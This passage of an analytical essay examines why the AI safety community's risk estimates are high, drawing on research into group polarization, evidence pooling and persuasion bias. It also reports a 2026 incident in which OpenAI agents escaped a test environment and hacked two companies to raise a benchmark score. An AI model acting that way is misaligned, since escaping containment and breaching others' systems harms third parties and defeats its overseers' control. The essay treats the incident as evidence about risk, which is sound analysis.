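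*Why They Disagree* (2025) comes closer to counting the arguments in a pool. It extracted the main optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, jobs and human relationships from Lex Fridman's podcast. A researcher could apply the same method to LessWrong and check which of the podcast's arguments never appear there. This wouldn't show how much the missing arguments matter, because the method doesn't assess whether arguments are sound.

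An argument can also be widely published without being well developed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that three of the most popular counterarguments had received little or no attention in academic literature, so it reconstructed them from what critics had written. If twenty people spend ten years repairing one argument while another remains a paragraph in a newspaper, the first will look much stronger even if both began equally promising. The published sceptical arguments may therefore be weaker than they could be, and in that case a reader who judges both sides fairly as written would still end up too worried.

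### What long-standing members already know

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, started an entry for the Future Fund's prize arguing that the risk was higher than 15%. He assumed that Beckstead had read most of the same arguments, so he thought some other belief must explain their disagreement, and he got stuck because he didn't know which. His difficulty and the small effect of the 2023 contest on its judges suggest that veterans have few new arguments left to hear. If so, further discussion should barely change their views.

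But we can't tell from saturation how a veteran reached her present estimate. Suppose she joined at 5%, climbed to 30% in two years as she worked through a one-sided pool of arguments, and has stayed there since. She would be almost impossible to move in a contest held today, exactly as if she had joined at 30%.

A veteran forum reader can also know every argument in the pool and still lack the ones nobody has written. The pool keeps growing because each new AI system gives people something to argue about. If worried researchers are the first to study and interpret the system, even she will hear mostly their side.

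## Discussion among like-minded people and the pull of peers' opinions

Much of the AI safety community's conversation about risk is enclave deliberation, because members mostly talk to people who are already worried. But like-minded groups do not always polarize. In a Colorado experiment, liberals and conservatives each became more extreme after talking among themselves, but in a Finnish experiment, opponents of immigration became more tolerant of it after several hours of talking to one another. The experiments differed in their rules and in what participants knew about each other, and the AI safety community has something in common with both.

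### Sunstein's argument about enclaves

In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) asks why we should expect discussion to improve a group's views if it predictably pushes the group further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose one group puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 30%, and discussion moves them to 3% and 40%. Whatever the true risk is, at least one group has moved further from it. This would happen even if everyone were sensible and honest.

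Sunstein thinks the internet has made enclaves easier to form. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, he describes liberals who jump from one liberal blog to another and conservatives who read only what they find congenial. He calls the result "enclave extremism".

However, Sunstein also considers enclaves a safeguard against injustice, because people with low status or unpopular opinions often keep quiet in mixed company. *Going to Extremes* (Sunstein, 2009) gives an example from China, where some arguments that later became influential in society emerged in small groups, and people seldom voiced them in larger groups with many men present. Sunstein adds that women, African Americans and religious conservatives sometimes silence themselves in Western countries too, which deprives everyone else of information.

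The AI safety community may have benefited in this way. A researcher who worried about human extinction when most of her field thought the idea absurd could develop her argument among sympathetic colleagues without having to defend it against ridicule. But this benefit is greatest while an idea is new and unpopular. Inside the community today, people who think the risk is tiny are probably the most likely to keep quiet, and they might need a separate enclave where they can develop their arguments.

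### Two cities in Colorado

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants met in groups of about six, all from the same city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They recorded their opinions privately before and after trying to agree on a group position.

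On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions grew more alike within the groups and further apart between the two cities. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie stress that even the anonymous opinions became more extreme and more uniform. Participants were therefore not just conforming in public, although some may have felt committed to a position they had helped negotiate minutes earlier.

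The study is small. Its 63 participants influenced one another within their groups, so it provides about ten independent observations. It also concerned political issues on which many people see their opinions as part of their identity, so it is a better guide to a community with a strong shared identity than to a loose collection of researchers.

### Like-minded groups in Finland

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, invited people from the Turku region to spend a day discussing immigration. They first measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most favourable) and left out people near the middle. 86 opponents and 121 supporters came, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups of about eight. Some groups were like-minded, and others had four people from each side. Everyone heard a briefing on basic facts. A moderator then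 read out rules about respecting others and justifying opinions, and intervened if anyone dominated the discussion or withdrew from it.

Opponents in like-minded groups became less hostile, the opposite of what group polarization would produce. Their average rose from 5.05 to 5.73 by the end of the day and to 6.15 three weeks later, when 11 of the 42 had moved to the favourable side. Opponents in mixed groups moved further by the end of the day, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in like-minded groups did polarize, but only from 10.44 to 10.73.

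These results are less reassuring when compared with a control group that filled in the surveys but did not attend. In that group, opponents became about half a point more favourable and supporters about half a point less, so the gap between them shrank by about one point without any discussion. The gap between the like-minded groups shrank by only about 0.4 points, leaving them about 0.6 points further apart than expected without discussion. The comparison is rough because the control group started from slightly different averages, but it suggests that like-minded discussion may have slowed a drift towards the middle that would have happened anyway.

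The opponents may also have softened their answers because hostility to immigrants attracts disapproval in Finland. But the surveys were anonymous, and the answers of opponents in like-minded groups continued to shift after they went home.

Learning facts may have limited how extreme the groups became. Participants' share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, and like-minded groups learned as much as mixed ones. Among the supporters in like-minded groups, only those who had learned nothing became more extreme. Personality and background seem to have mattered less. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues found in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (2017) that the people in a Finnish experiment on immigration who became more extreme had much the same social, cognitive and emotional profiles as those who became more moderate.

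Another experiment tested the rules directly. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), researchers divided people by their attitudes to a linguistic minority and randomly gave some like-minded groups rules for fair discussion. Only the groups without rules polarized. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Finland and Colorado, which differed in many ways besides the rules.

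### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers gather a random sample of the public, divide it randomly into small groups, and provide balanced reading, moderators and experts who answer questions. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 cases, each one group's opinions on one issue. James Fishkin, who invented the method, was a co-author.

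The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases. The typical group moved about 2 points towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 100. Individual opinions changed by about 20 points on average, so participants weren't ignoring the discussion. Members' opinions grew more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly.

These groups contained people from both sides, so they can't show what happens when everyone is like-minded. They do show that discussion doesn't always strengthen a group's initial leaning. Luskin and colleagues think three features of the polls help prevent polarization: participants don't have to reach a decision together, organisers discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, and random assignment exposes them to a range of arguments. The Colorado results call for caution because participants there were asked to agree, which tends to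 make people's views more alike.

The same analysis suggests that moving towards an extreme is not always a mistake, because inattention and ignorance keep many people's opinions near the middle of the scale. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe might answer 50%, then 3% or 90% after studying the subject. Her new opinion is more extreme but may be better informed.

### Sharing estimates without conversation

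In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) had participants answer politically charged factual questions without talking to one another. Participants saw numerical answers from anonymous members of their own party and could then revise their own. Networks containing only Republicans or only Democrats became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, so like-minded people do not always make one another more biased.

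This can happen when people who know more about a question change their answers less. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three people guess 10, 20 and 30, an average of 20. If the person at 10 is confident and stays there while the others move halfway to the average, the answers become 10, 20 and 25, and the average falls to about 18. If the person at 30 stays put instead, the answers become 15, 20 and 30, and the average rises to about 22. Sharing estimates helps in the first case because the confident person is also the best informed. In the AI safety community, nobody can yet check whether the people with the firmest estimates are the best informed.

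In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker also warns that his participants wanted to be accurate. A group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently.

Other research on shared estimates is less encouraging. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on the combination of the initial estimates and how concentrated influence is in a few people. This is a concern for AI safety, where a few writers and researchers have many readers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that a group that starts with a bias can cluster more tightly around the wrong answer once its members see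 one another's estimates. The members then appear to have found the truth independently.

### How the AI safety community compares

The table sets the three studies with little or no polarization beside the AI safety community.

| Condition | Grönlund and colleagues | Luskin and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | AI safety community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Strangers in like-minded or mixed groups | Random members of the public | Anonymous members of one party | Colleagues and friends, mostly worried |
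| Moderators | Yes | Yes | No conversation | On forums, mainly for conduct |
| Balanced briefing | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the course or event |
| Final answers | Private | Private | Anonymous | Often public, under real names |
| Question | Policy attitudes | Policy attitudes | Facts with known answers | A probability that nobody can yet check |

The Finnish participants did not know that their group was like-minded, so they had little reason to see themselves as a team. Members of the AI safety community know that they share a concern, and many have built careers around it. In Berkeley and London, safety researchers from different organisations share offices, and some members also share houses, so a researcher may discuss AI risk with both her colleagues and her housemates. Disagreeing could have more serious consequences for her than for a participant in Colorado, who risked about fifteen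 minutes of awkwardness. If she came to think the danger was negligible, she might put her job, her home and several friendships under strain.

Close contact can also make disagreement easier. Friends can test an unpopular opinion in private before they have to defend it, and they may forgive disagreements that would end a conversation between strangers. Whether shared houses and offices narrow the range of opinion depends on how people treat the first person to disagree, and no survey of the community seems to have measured how they do.

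Conferences are harder to classify. The leaders' survey answers suggest that participants in the 2026 summit held mixed views on the size of the risk but were like-minded about its importance. Discussion there might bring estimates of the risk closer together while making everyone more certain that the subject matters.

The community's forecasting norms should limit polarization. Many members admire people who state probabilities, keep records of their predictions and change their minds publicly, which resembles the desire for accuracy in the partisan networks. But these norms have less effect on questions that don't resolve, so they probably influence members' forecasts of next year's AI systems more than their estimates of catastrophe. A forecaster who gives extinction a 90% chance can attribute humanity's survival to luck, and no one would survive an extinction to criticise a forecaster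 who wrongly gave it 1%.

Open dissent is another partial safeguard. Funders have paid for criticism, and some sceptical essays have scored well on the forums. But a forum moderator can't see a reader who decided not to post, whereas a moderator in Finland could turn to someone who had said nothing for an hour. We can see from open dissent that some people feel free to disagree, but we learn little about those who don't.

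### Estimates published under people's names

When a researcher publishes a risk estimate under her name, readers learn what she believes about AI and also form an opinion of her. Her colleagues may think she is complacent if the number is low, and an official may think she is hysterical if it is high. She may therefore adjust her answer to suit her audience, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose someone privately believes the risk is 20%, but moves her public answer a quarter of the way towards the figure her audience would most respect. She tells colleagues who respect 40% that the risk is 25% and officials who respect 4% that it is 16%, and each adjustment is small enough to look like rounding.

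Small adjustments can add up because people treat each other's stated estimates as evidence. If ten colleagues privately believe 20% but all say 25%, a newcomer will reasonably conclude that informed opinion is 25%. If she adopts that estimate and makes the same adjustment, she will say about 29%. The public average can therefore rise without anyone finding a new argument or trying to deceive others.

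Publishing an estimate can also make people slower to change it, in either direction. Someone known for a 70% estimate who comes to believe 30% has to explain what changed, and so does someone who moves from 5% to 30%. This may help preserve the wide range of estimates among leaders, since several of them would have to retract a public position to move towards the middle. Published figures can also correct false impressions of what peers think. Such impressions are common, and forecasters in a debate about AI risk held them too.

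### Deferring to peers and fitting in

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes between following peers because they seem to have better information and following them because disagreement is uncomfortable. The first, deference, is often sensible. An engineer who puts the risk at 10% may reasonably move to 20% when she learns that a careful colleague with ten years' experience in the field puts it at 30%.

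If she is deferring to knowledge, she should give the same answer in an anonymous survey, and she should lower her estimate when an equally careful colleague says 2%. If she wants to fit in, her answer will depend more on who is listening, and she will move more easily towards her friends' views than away from them. Anonymity isn't a perfect test, because the Colorado participants' private opinions changed too, and a person who adopts a view to avoid friction may come to believe it.

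People can also easily mistake one motive for the other. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that participants thought people who shared their politics were better at tasks unrelated to politics. Participants turned to those people for help even when others were more accurate, and were more influenced by them. If agreement about AI has a similar effect, a worried researcher might sincerely defer to the people she considers the best judges, but consider them the best partly because they are worried too.

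Even well-founded deference can keep information from the group. Suppose two respected researchers put the risk at 40%. A third has a good reason to believe it is 10%, but assumes the others have already considered that reason and says 35%. A fourth sees that the three nearly agree and also says 35%. The third researcher acted modestly and perhaps reasonably, but her colleagues never learn the reason that might have changed their minds.

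Some members try to prevent this by giving two numbers, one based only on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. The third researcher would then say "10% on my own, 35% after deferring", and somebody might ask her why. The method works less well for people who have shared an office for years, because they may no longer know which of their thoughts came from a colleague.

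### Pressure to sound more or less worried

Nobody appears to have measured how far members' public estimates differ from their private ones. The available evidence is a few personal accounts, which can show that pressure occurs but not how common it is.

Some accounts suggest pressure to sound more worried, including those from a person who criticized the field's shared outlook on the Effective Altruism Forum and a contributor who lost votes for defining machine-learning terms. Neither reported giving a higher estimate than they believed, so their accounts are better evidence of an uncomfortable atmosphere than of inflated estimates.

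Others describe pressure to sound calmer. OpenAI reportedly set a higher bar for claims about AI's downsides, which would have given its staff a reason to understate the danger. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture complained that people in AI safety were hiding their level of worry because they thought moderation was a better strategy. Soares made a similar complaint in 2025 and urged people who work on AI policy to say plainly what they believe. In his experience, listeners respond better when a speaker treats the danger as an obvious concern than when she seems embarrassed by it. All three men think the risk is very high and want others to say so, so they may be more likely to notice when worried people stay quiet than when unworried people do.

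A safety researcher who wants a university post, or wants a minister to read her report, may fear being dismissed if she puts the risk from AI at 50%. She can avoid this without lying by talking about cyberattacks or by calling the risk "serious". An official who hears only such testimony would underestimate how worried she is, while a reader who knows her only from a forum might overestimate it.

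A survey could measure both kinds of pressure by randomly assigning members to answer anonymously or under their names. If the named estimates were higher on average, members would seem to be exaggerating for their peers, and if they were lower, members would seem to be understating for outsiders. The researchers would also need to compare named and anonymous answers within each organisation, since exaggeration in one and understatement in another could cancel out in the overall average.

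## The case for rational convergence on shared evidence

People who honestly pool what they know can move a long way in the direction they already leaned without making a mistake. On the rational convergence view, this is how the AI safety community reached its high risk estimates. Members noticed different reasons to worry, shared them, and arrived at estimates that the combined evidence supports.

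### Five people pool their evidence

Suppose five people each start by giving AI catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. Each then finds one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the five pieces are independent. All five now have odds of 2:9, or 18%. When they share what they found, each learns four more pieces and doubles her odds four more times, to 32:9, or 78%.

After the meeting, 78% is the right answer, and anyone who stayed at 18% would be ignoring four-fifths of the evidence. Yet a psychologist who measured the group's opinions before and after the meeting would record strong group polarization.

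Now suppose all five had found the same piece of evidence. Each would still come to the meeting at 18%, but they would learn nothing from one another, so they should also leave at 18%. If they mistook one another's reports for new evidence, they would reach 78% again, which would now be far too high. If they had two different pieces of evidence between them, the right answer would be 31%, and with three it would be 47%.

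The estimates before the meeting are the same in every version, so a survey of estimates cannot show how far the group should move. Someone would have to ask the members why they are worried and trace each reason to its source.

Persuasive-arguments theory describes much the same exchange, so the laboratory evidence on group polarization is less damaging to the community than it may seem. Isenberg found that arguments usually had a larger effect than social comparison, and a good new argument is a good reason to change one's mind. Shifting after seeing only other people's answers may also be reasonable. The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that other people's opinions are evidence, and that every social comparison study he has seen fails to control for this.

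### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two rational people must have equal posteriors for an event if they have the same priors and those posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is a person's probability before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is their probability afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

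The two people can reach agreement by sharing only their estimates, without showing each other their evidence. For example, Carla and David both start at odds of 1:9, and each knows that the other did. Carla sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and announces 18%. David sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and announces a little under 4%. Each can work out from the other's estimate how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both multiply 1:9 by 2 and by 1/3, and agree on 2:27, or about 7%. In less tidy cases, they might have to announce new estimates several times before they agree.

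The leaders surveyed at the 2026 summit gave answers from 5% to 95%, so the theorem's conditions clearly do not hold in the AI safety community. Members have very different priors. Their posteriors are not common knowledge either, since many never publish an estimate, some may publish one that differs from their private one, and people use "doom" to mean different outcomes. The proof also assumes that both people update correctly on true information and know this about each other. A researcher who suspects that a colleague has misread the evidence can reasonably keep disagreeing with him, as sceptical and concerned forecasters did after debating AI risk.

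People with different priors, like Ann at 10% and Ben at 1% in the earlier example, can converge in percentage terms if they see enough of the same evidence, agree on its likelihood ratios, and did not start out completely certain. But Ann's odds start out 11 times as high as Ben's and remain 11 times as high after they both update on that evidence.

If community members' estimates are closer together in odds than outsiders' estimates, the reason cannot be that members read the same papers and gave them the same weight. Members may have started closer together, which is selection, or deferred to one another. They may also have started with different evidence and pooled it, as Carla and David did, which is the only one of these explanations that supports rational convergence.

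### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling goes wrong when people can't tell which evidence they have already counted. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to account for repeated information "persuasion bias". In their model, people repeatedly average their own estimate with those of the people they listen to. A researcher who does this every week forgets that her colleague's estimate already includes the one she gave him last week. A person's influence on the final consensus then depends on both her accuracy and how well connected she is.

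Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the model by asking groups of four to estimate a hidden number. Each participant received an equally reliable private clue. Participants then sent estimates along fixed connections sixteen times, and earned more the closer they came to the number. When everyone spoke and listened to two others, the model predicted that each clue would have a 25% weight in the group's final answer. In a lopsided network, where one participant spoke to all three others, it predicted a weight of 38% for that participant's clue and only 7% for another's. In both networks, the weights in participants' estimates moved towards the predicted ones, and came close to them with experience.

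Participants' influence also depended on indirect connections. Two participants in the lopsided network each spoke to two people, but one had a weight of 19% in the model and the other 36%, because the second spoke to the participant everybody heard. Similarly, an AI safety researcher with only a handful of readers could have great influence if one of those readers writes a popular blog.

Researchers still dispute the details. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) found that people gain influence by listening to many others as well as by being heard. When Brandts and colleagues repeated the experiment with that study's lopsided network, the simpler model still fitted their results. On either account, participants failed to correct for repetition.

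The lopsided network could push a consensus on risk up or down. If the two most influential people put the risk at 40% and the other two put it at 10%, the predicted weights give a consensus of 32%, compared with a fair average of 25%. If the estimates are swapped, the consensus is 18%. In this model, persuasion bias would therefore push the AI safety community's consensus too high only if its best-connected members started out more worried than the rest.

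DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias makes people's opinions on many separate issues line up along a single spectrum. The tool and agent views that Field found among AI experts look a little like this pattern, since an expert's opinion about switching off an AI helped to predict their opinion about catastrophe. But those beliefs are also logically related, so careful thinkers would hold them together even without persuasion bias.

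Double counting is common even without a network, as Enke and Zimmermann found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). On their measure, 0 means that someone corrects fully for overlapping sources and 1 means that they treat them as completely separate. The median participant scored 0.68. Higher stakes barely helped, with a median of 0.65, but the median fell to zero when the task was simple. So people can correct for overlap when it is easy to see. In debates about AI it usually isn't, because arguments heard in conversation rarely come with a list of sources.

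### Shifts that people can predict

The five people who went from 18% to 78% could not have predicted the rise, because each knew only her own evidence before the meeting. A psychologist who had seen all five answers could have predicted it. If each person's evidence either doubles or halves the odds, and points the right way two-thirds of the time, a member at 18% has about a 20% chance of leaving the meeting more worried and a 50% chance of leaving less worried. The probability-weighted average of her possible estimates after the meeting is exactly 18%.

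This holds in general for standard Bayesians, who update their odds in the way described so far. As Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, their present belief must match their best estimate of their later belief. If a student expects a course on AI safety to raise her estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%, her estimate should already be higher than 10%.

Real people often break this rule. Dorst gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no view, but he could predict which view he would adopt at each university, even though his choice of university was no evidence about whether the distinction was sound.

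Dorst argues that such people need not be irrational, because evidence is often ambiguous, and people may find it easier to recognise when it points one way than the other. For example, a reader might give a claim a 50% chance before seeing an argument for it that she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. She would give the claim 60% if she knew the argument was good and 40% if she knew it was bad. If good arguments are easier to recognise than bad ones, she might become 90% sure that a good argument is good, which raises her confidence in the claim to 58%, but only 60% sure that a bad argument is bad, which lowers it to 48%. On average she ends up at 53%.

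Whichever kind of argument she reads, she ends up with a better idea of how good it is, so reading it was sensible. But a hundred such arguments from the same side could change her view a great deal. In Dorst's simulations, groups that saw arguments from opposite sides grew steadily further apart in their views.

The drift disappears if readers check every argument and always find the flaw when there is one. If they find only some of the flaws, checking can weaken the drift or reverse it. This is encouraging for a community whose members like to scrutinise arguments, as long as they also scrutinise the alarming ones. Dorst also shows that it can be reasonable for a person to check arguments she already doubts more carefully, because she is more likely to find flaws in them. In one of his examples, someone who gives a claim a 25% chance checks a study that supports it, and her estimate falls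 on average to about 24.2%. A worried researcher who checked every sceptical essay this way but skimmed the alarming ones could come to see the risk as higher, even though each decision about what to check was sensible.

Dorst calls his model of arguments speculative and doesn't claim to have shown that real polarization is rational. Even if he is right, his theory supports the members' rationality more than their conclusion. If a year of reading about AI risk would have raised someone's estimate nearly as much even if the danger were small, an outsider can learn very little about the danger from that increase.

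### Reasons that people forget

Limited memory can also keep reasonable people from agreeing. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, simulated groups of 50 people who took turns sharing reasons for or against a claim. (The paper uses "group polarization" to mean that a community splits into opposing camps.) Members who remembered everything always ended up agreeing. So did those who could remember only seven reasons and always dropped the weakest, as long as the group had no new information from outside or everyone could find the same strongest reasons.

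Other simulated people dropped the weakest reason against whichever view their reasons supported overall. These groups usually split into two camps, each confident and internally united, and only 45 of 1,000 runs ended with everyone on the same side. When the simulated people also received new reasons from outside the group, none of the 1,000 runs ended in agreement, and the camps moved further apart. Steady news about AI could therefore entrench both worried people and sceptics, even if they responded to all of it in good faith.

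Singer and colleagues defend this way of forgetting with the example of Ada, who can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim and of strength 6 and 8 against it, so she narrowly rejects it. Then she learns a new reason of strength 5 in favour, and the balance becomes 4 in favour. If she forgets the weakest reason, which is the new one, she returns to a view she has just seen is wrong. If she instead forgets the weaker reason against the claim, she keeps the right view.

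But she also becomes overconfident. Her remaining reasons favour the claim by 10, though everything she had learned favoured it by only 4. If she did this for years, she might sincerely report overwhelming evidence for a claim that the full evidence had only ever slightly favoured. People can guard against this by keeping notes, and the AI safety community has searchable archives of old objections, though these help only members who search them.

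The model is deliberately simple, and its simulated people can't point out mistakes in each other's reasoning. Still, it shows that close agreement inside a group is weak evidence that the group is right, since both camps agreed internally and at least one of them had to be wrong.

### When a consensus is evidence

A consensus is most informative when people reach it for independent reasons. If one doctor makes a diagnosis from a blood test and another makes the same diagnosis from a scan, the patient has more reason to believe it than if both doctors had looked at the same scan. In AI safety, one researcher might be worried because of experiments on current models, another because companies are racing each other, and a third because computer security so often fails. If all three instead got their main reason from the same book, an outsider should count that reason only once.

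Diverse backgrounds help because they make it harder to attribute a group's agreement to something its members share, such as a temperament or an employer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to found modern AI, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These men have had different careers and run or worked for rival companies. But they have been exposed to many of the same arguments, and Amodei's wording could include disasters that most people would survive, so the similarity of their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

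A consensus also has to be open to reversal to be good evidence. If people would have agreed whatever the truth was, their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many of them share the view. Past changes of mind are some evidence that a group would respond to findings against its view.

People have revised their AI timelines in both directions. The median AI researcher's date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario and one of the community's best-known forecasters, moved his own forecasts later during 2025. We would expect this under the Bayesian rule about predictable shifts, because a forecaster who always revises her date in the same direction should anticipate the next revision and make it now. These revisions are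 good evidence that some members respond to evidence about timing. It is less clear whether they would revise their view of the danger as readily, since someone can move their forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2032 and remain just as sure that it will end badly.

### Shared evidence in 2025 and 2026

The rational convergence explanation is strongest when events that anyone can observe change the beliefs of people who don't talk to each other. According to Axios, within a year AI made very large advances in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. Members of the AI safety community had expected such advances and had argued for years that a capable AI might break rules to reach an ordinary goal.

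On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid AI development, said the incident had affected him "viscerally". He later suggested that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

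A week after the disclosure, staff at leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed. That day, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), citing break-ins by both OpenAI and Anthropic models. His concern is very unlikely to have come from years of conversation on LessWrong.

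However, an outsider could easily double count the evidence. If Altman, a congressman and hundreds of engineers all became more worried because of the same break-in, their worry is mostly one piece of evidence. The outsider can read about the break-in herself, so she should give their reactions extra weight only to the extent that they know something she doesn't. The engineers probably do, since they work with these systems every day.

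The letter's request is also more modest than a high p(doom) might suggest. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's own statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is similarly conditional, predicting that AI progress may one day be so fast that the world needs to pace it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign this letter as a precaution against an outcome they don't expect.

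### From capable AI to extinction

Progress in AI is only indirect evidence that AI will cause extinction. Consider someone who gives a 50% chance that anyone will build AI powerful enough to cause extinction, and a 10% chance of extinction if they do, so her overall estimate is 5%. If rapid progress convinces her that somebody will certainly build it, her estimate rises to 10%, and further progress can't raise it unless it also changes her mind about whether people can control such an AI. A colleague who also gives a 10% chance of extinction if it is built, but was already 95% sure that somebody would build it, goes only from 9.5% to 10%.

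Capability gains should therefore change the views of people who doubted that powerful AI was coming, and barely affect long-standing members of the AI safety community, who mostly expected it. These gains might bring outsiders' estimates closer to the community's. But they can't explain why so many members think powerful AI would probably be disastrous, because that judgment depends on whether humans could keep control of it.

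The July break-in bears more directly on control, but it still affects an estimate of extinction less than it first appears to. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. She puts the chance of extinction at 30% if it is and 2% if it isn't, or about 13% overall. If the break-in was twice as likely if AI is hard to control as if it isn't, her 40% becomes 57%, and her estimate of extinction rises to 18%. The evidence doubled her odds that AI will be hard to control but multiplied her odds of extinction by only about 1.4.

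People can also disagree about whether the break-in was twice as likely in such a world. A worried researcher sees agents that attack real companies for a better test score as an early version of the catastrophe she fears. A sceptic may see a badly secured test and agents that did what their training rewarded. He may also find the aftermath reassuring, because OpenAI disclosed the incident and, according to Altman, paused model training. Both have the same facts but assign them different likelihood ratios, so discussing those facts further may not resolve their disagreement.

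### Who signed the letter

AI company staff are also a selected group. Some joined to make the technology safer and were already worried when they arrived. If a company employs 5,000 people and 10% arrived worried, those 500 could all sign without anyone having changed their mind. The signatories also chose to sign, and the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues saw it and declined.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones on the first day. Nearly a quarter of the signatories kept their names off a fairly mild statement, which suggests that some of them expected signing publicly to harm them. Social pressure to sound worried can't easily explain the anonymous signatures, because nobody can win approval with them.

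Commercial motives are possible too. Axios reports that when Evan Hubinger said publicly that the odds of extinction within a decade were above 10%, many people thought he had either blundered or was deliberately using fear to promote Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. But staff who own shares could also lose money if governments slowed AI development, so it is unclear which way their interests would bias them.

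Altman's remarks are better evidence than most of the signatures because he had favoured rapid development and changed his tone after a particular event. He moved against his own earlier leaning, which neither selection nor group polarization explains well. But he was talking about the pace of development and didn't give a probability of extinction. He also had a company to defend after its agents had hacked two others, so he had good reason to sound concerned whatever he believed about the long-term risk.

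## Experiments on whether AI risk arguments change estimates

Arguments can explain the AI safety community's high risk estimates only if people who hear them become more worried. Several researchers have tested this by asking people for an estimate, giving them an argument, an article or a talk, and then asking again. Average estimates rose by about 1 to 7 percentage points, while the gap between the estimates of the community's leaders and those of AI researchers is about 15 points. A rise is consistent with both group polarization and rational convergence, but if the arguments had changed nobody's estimate, selection would be the most likely explanation of the gap.

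### Ten arguments for worrying about AI

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) summarises the main arguments and lists counterarguments under each one. AI Impacts then tried the arguments on members of the American public. The last column of the table shows roughly how much each one raised people's estimates compared with the others.

| Argument | Main claim | A listed counterargument | Effect in the poll |
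|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may help some people bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that gives people power | Among the largest |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon | Among the largest |
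| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also help people take part faster | Among the largest |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, so a superior AI will dominate humans | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not clearly dominated them | Middling |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare | AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans | Middling |
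| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AIs that make them better | People can make AIs compete for their custom, as companies do | Middling |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their AIs work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them | Among the smallest |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off | AI's effect on most competitive situations is unclear | Among the smallest |
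| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which tend to bring large risks | Electricity has very large effects too, but few people think it threatens humanity | Among the smallest |
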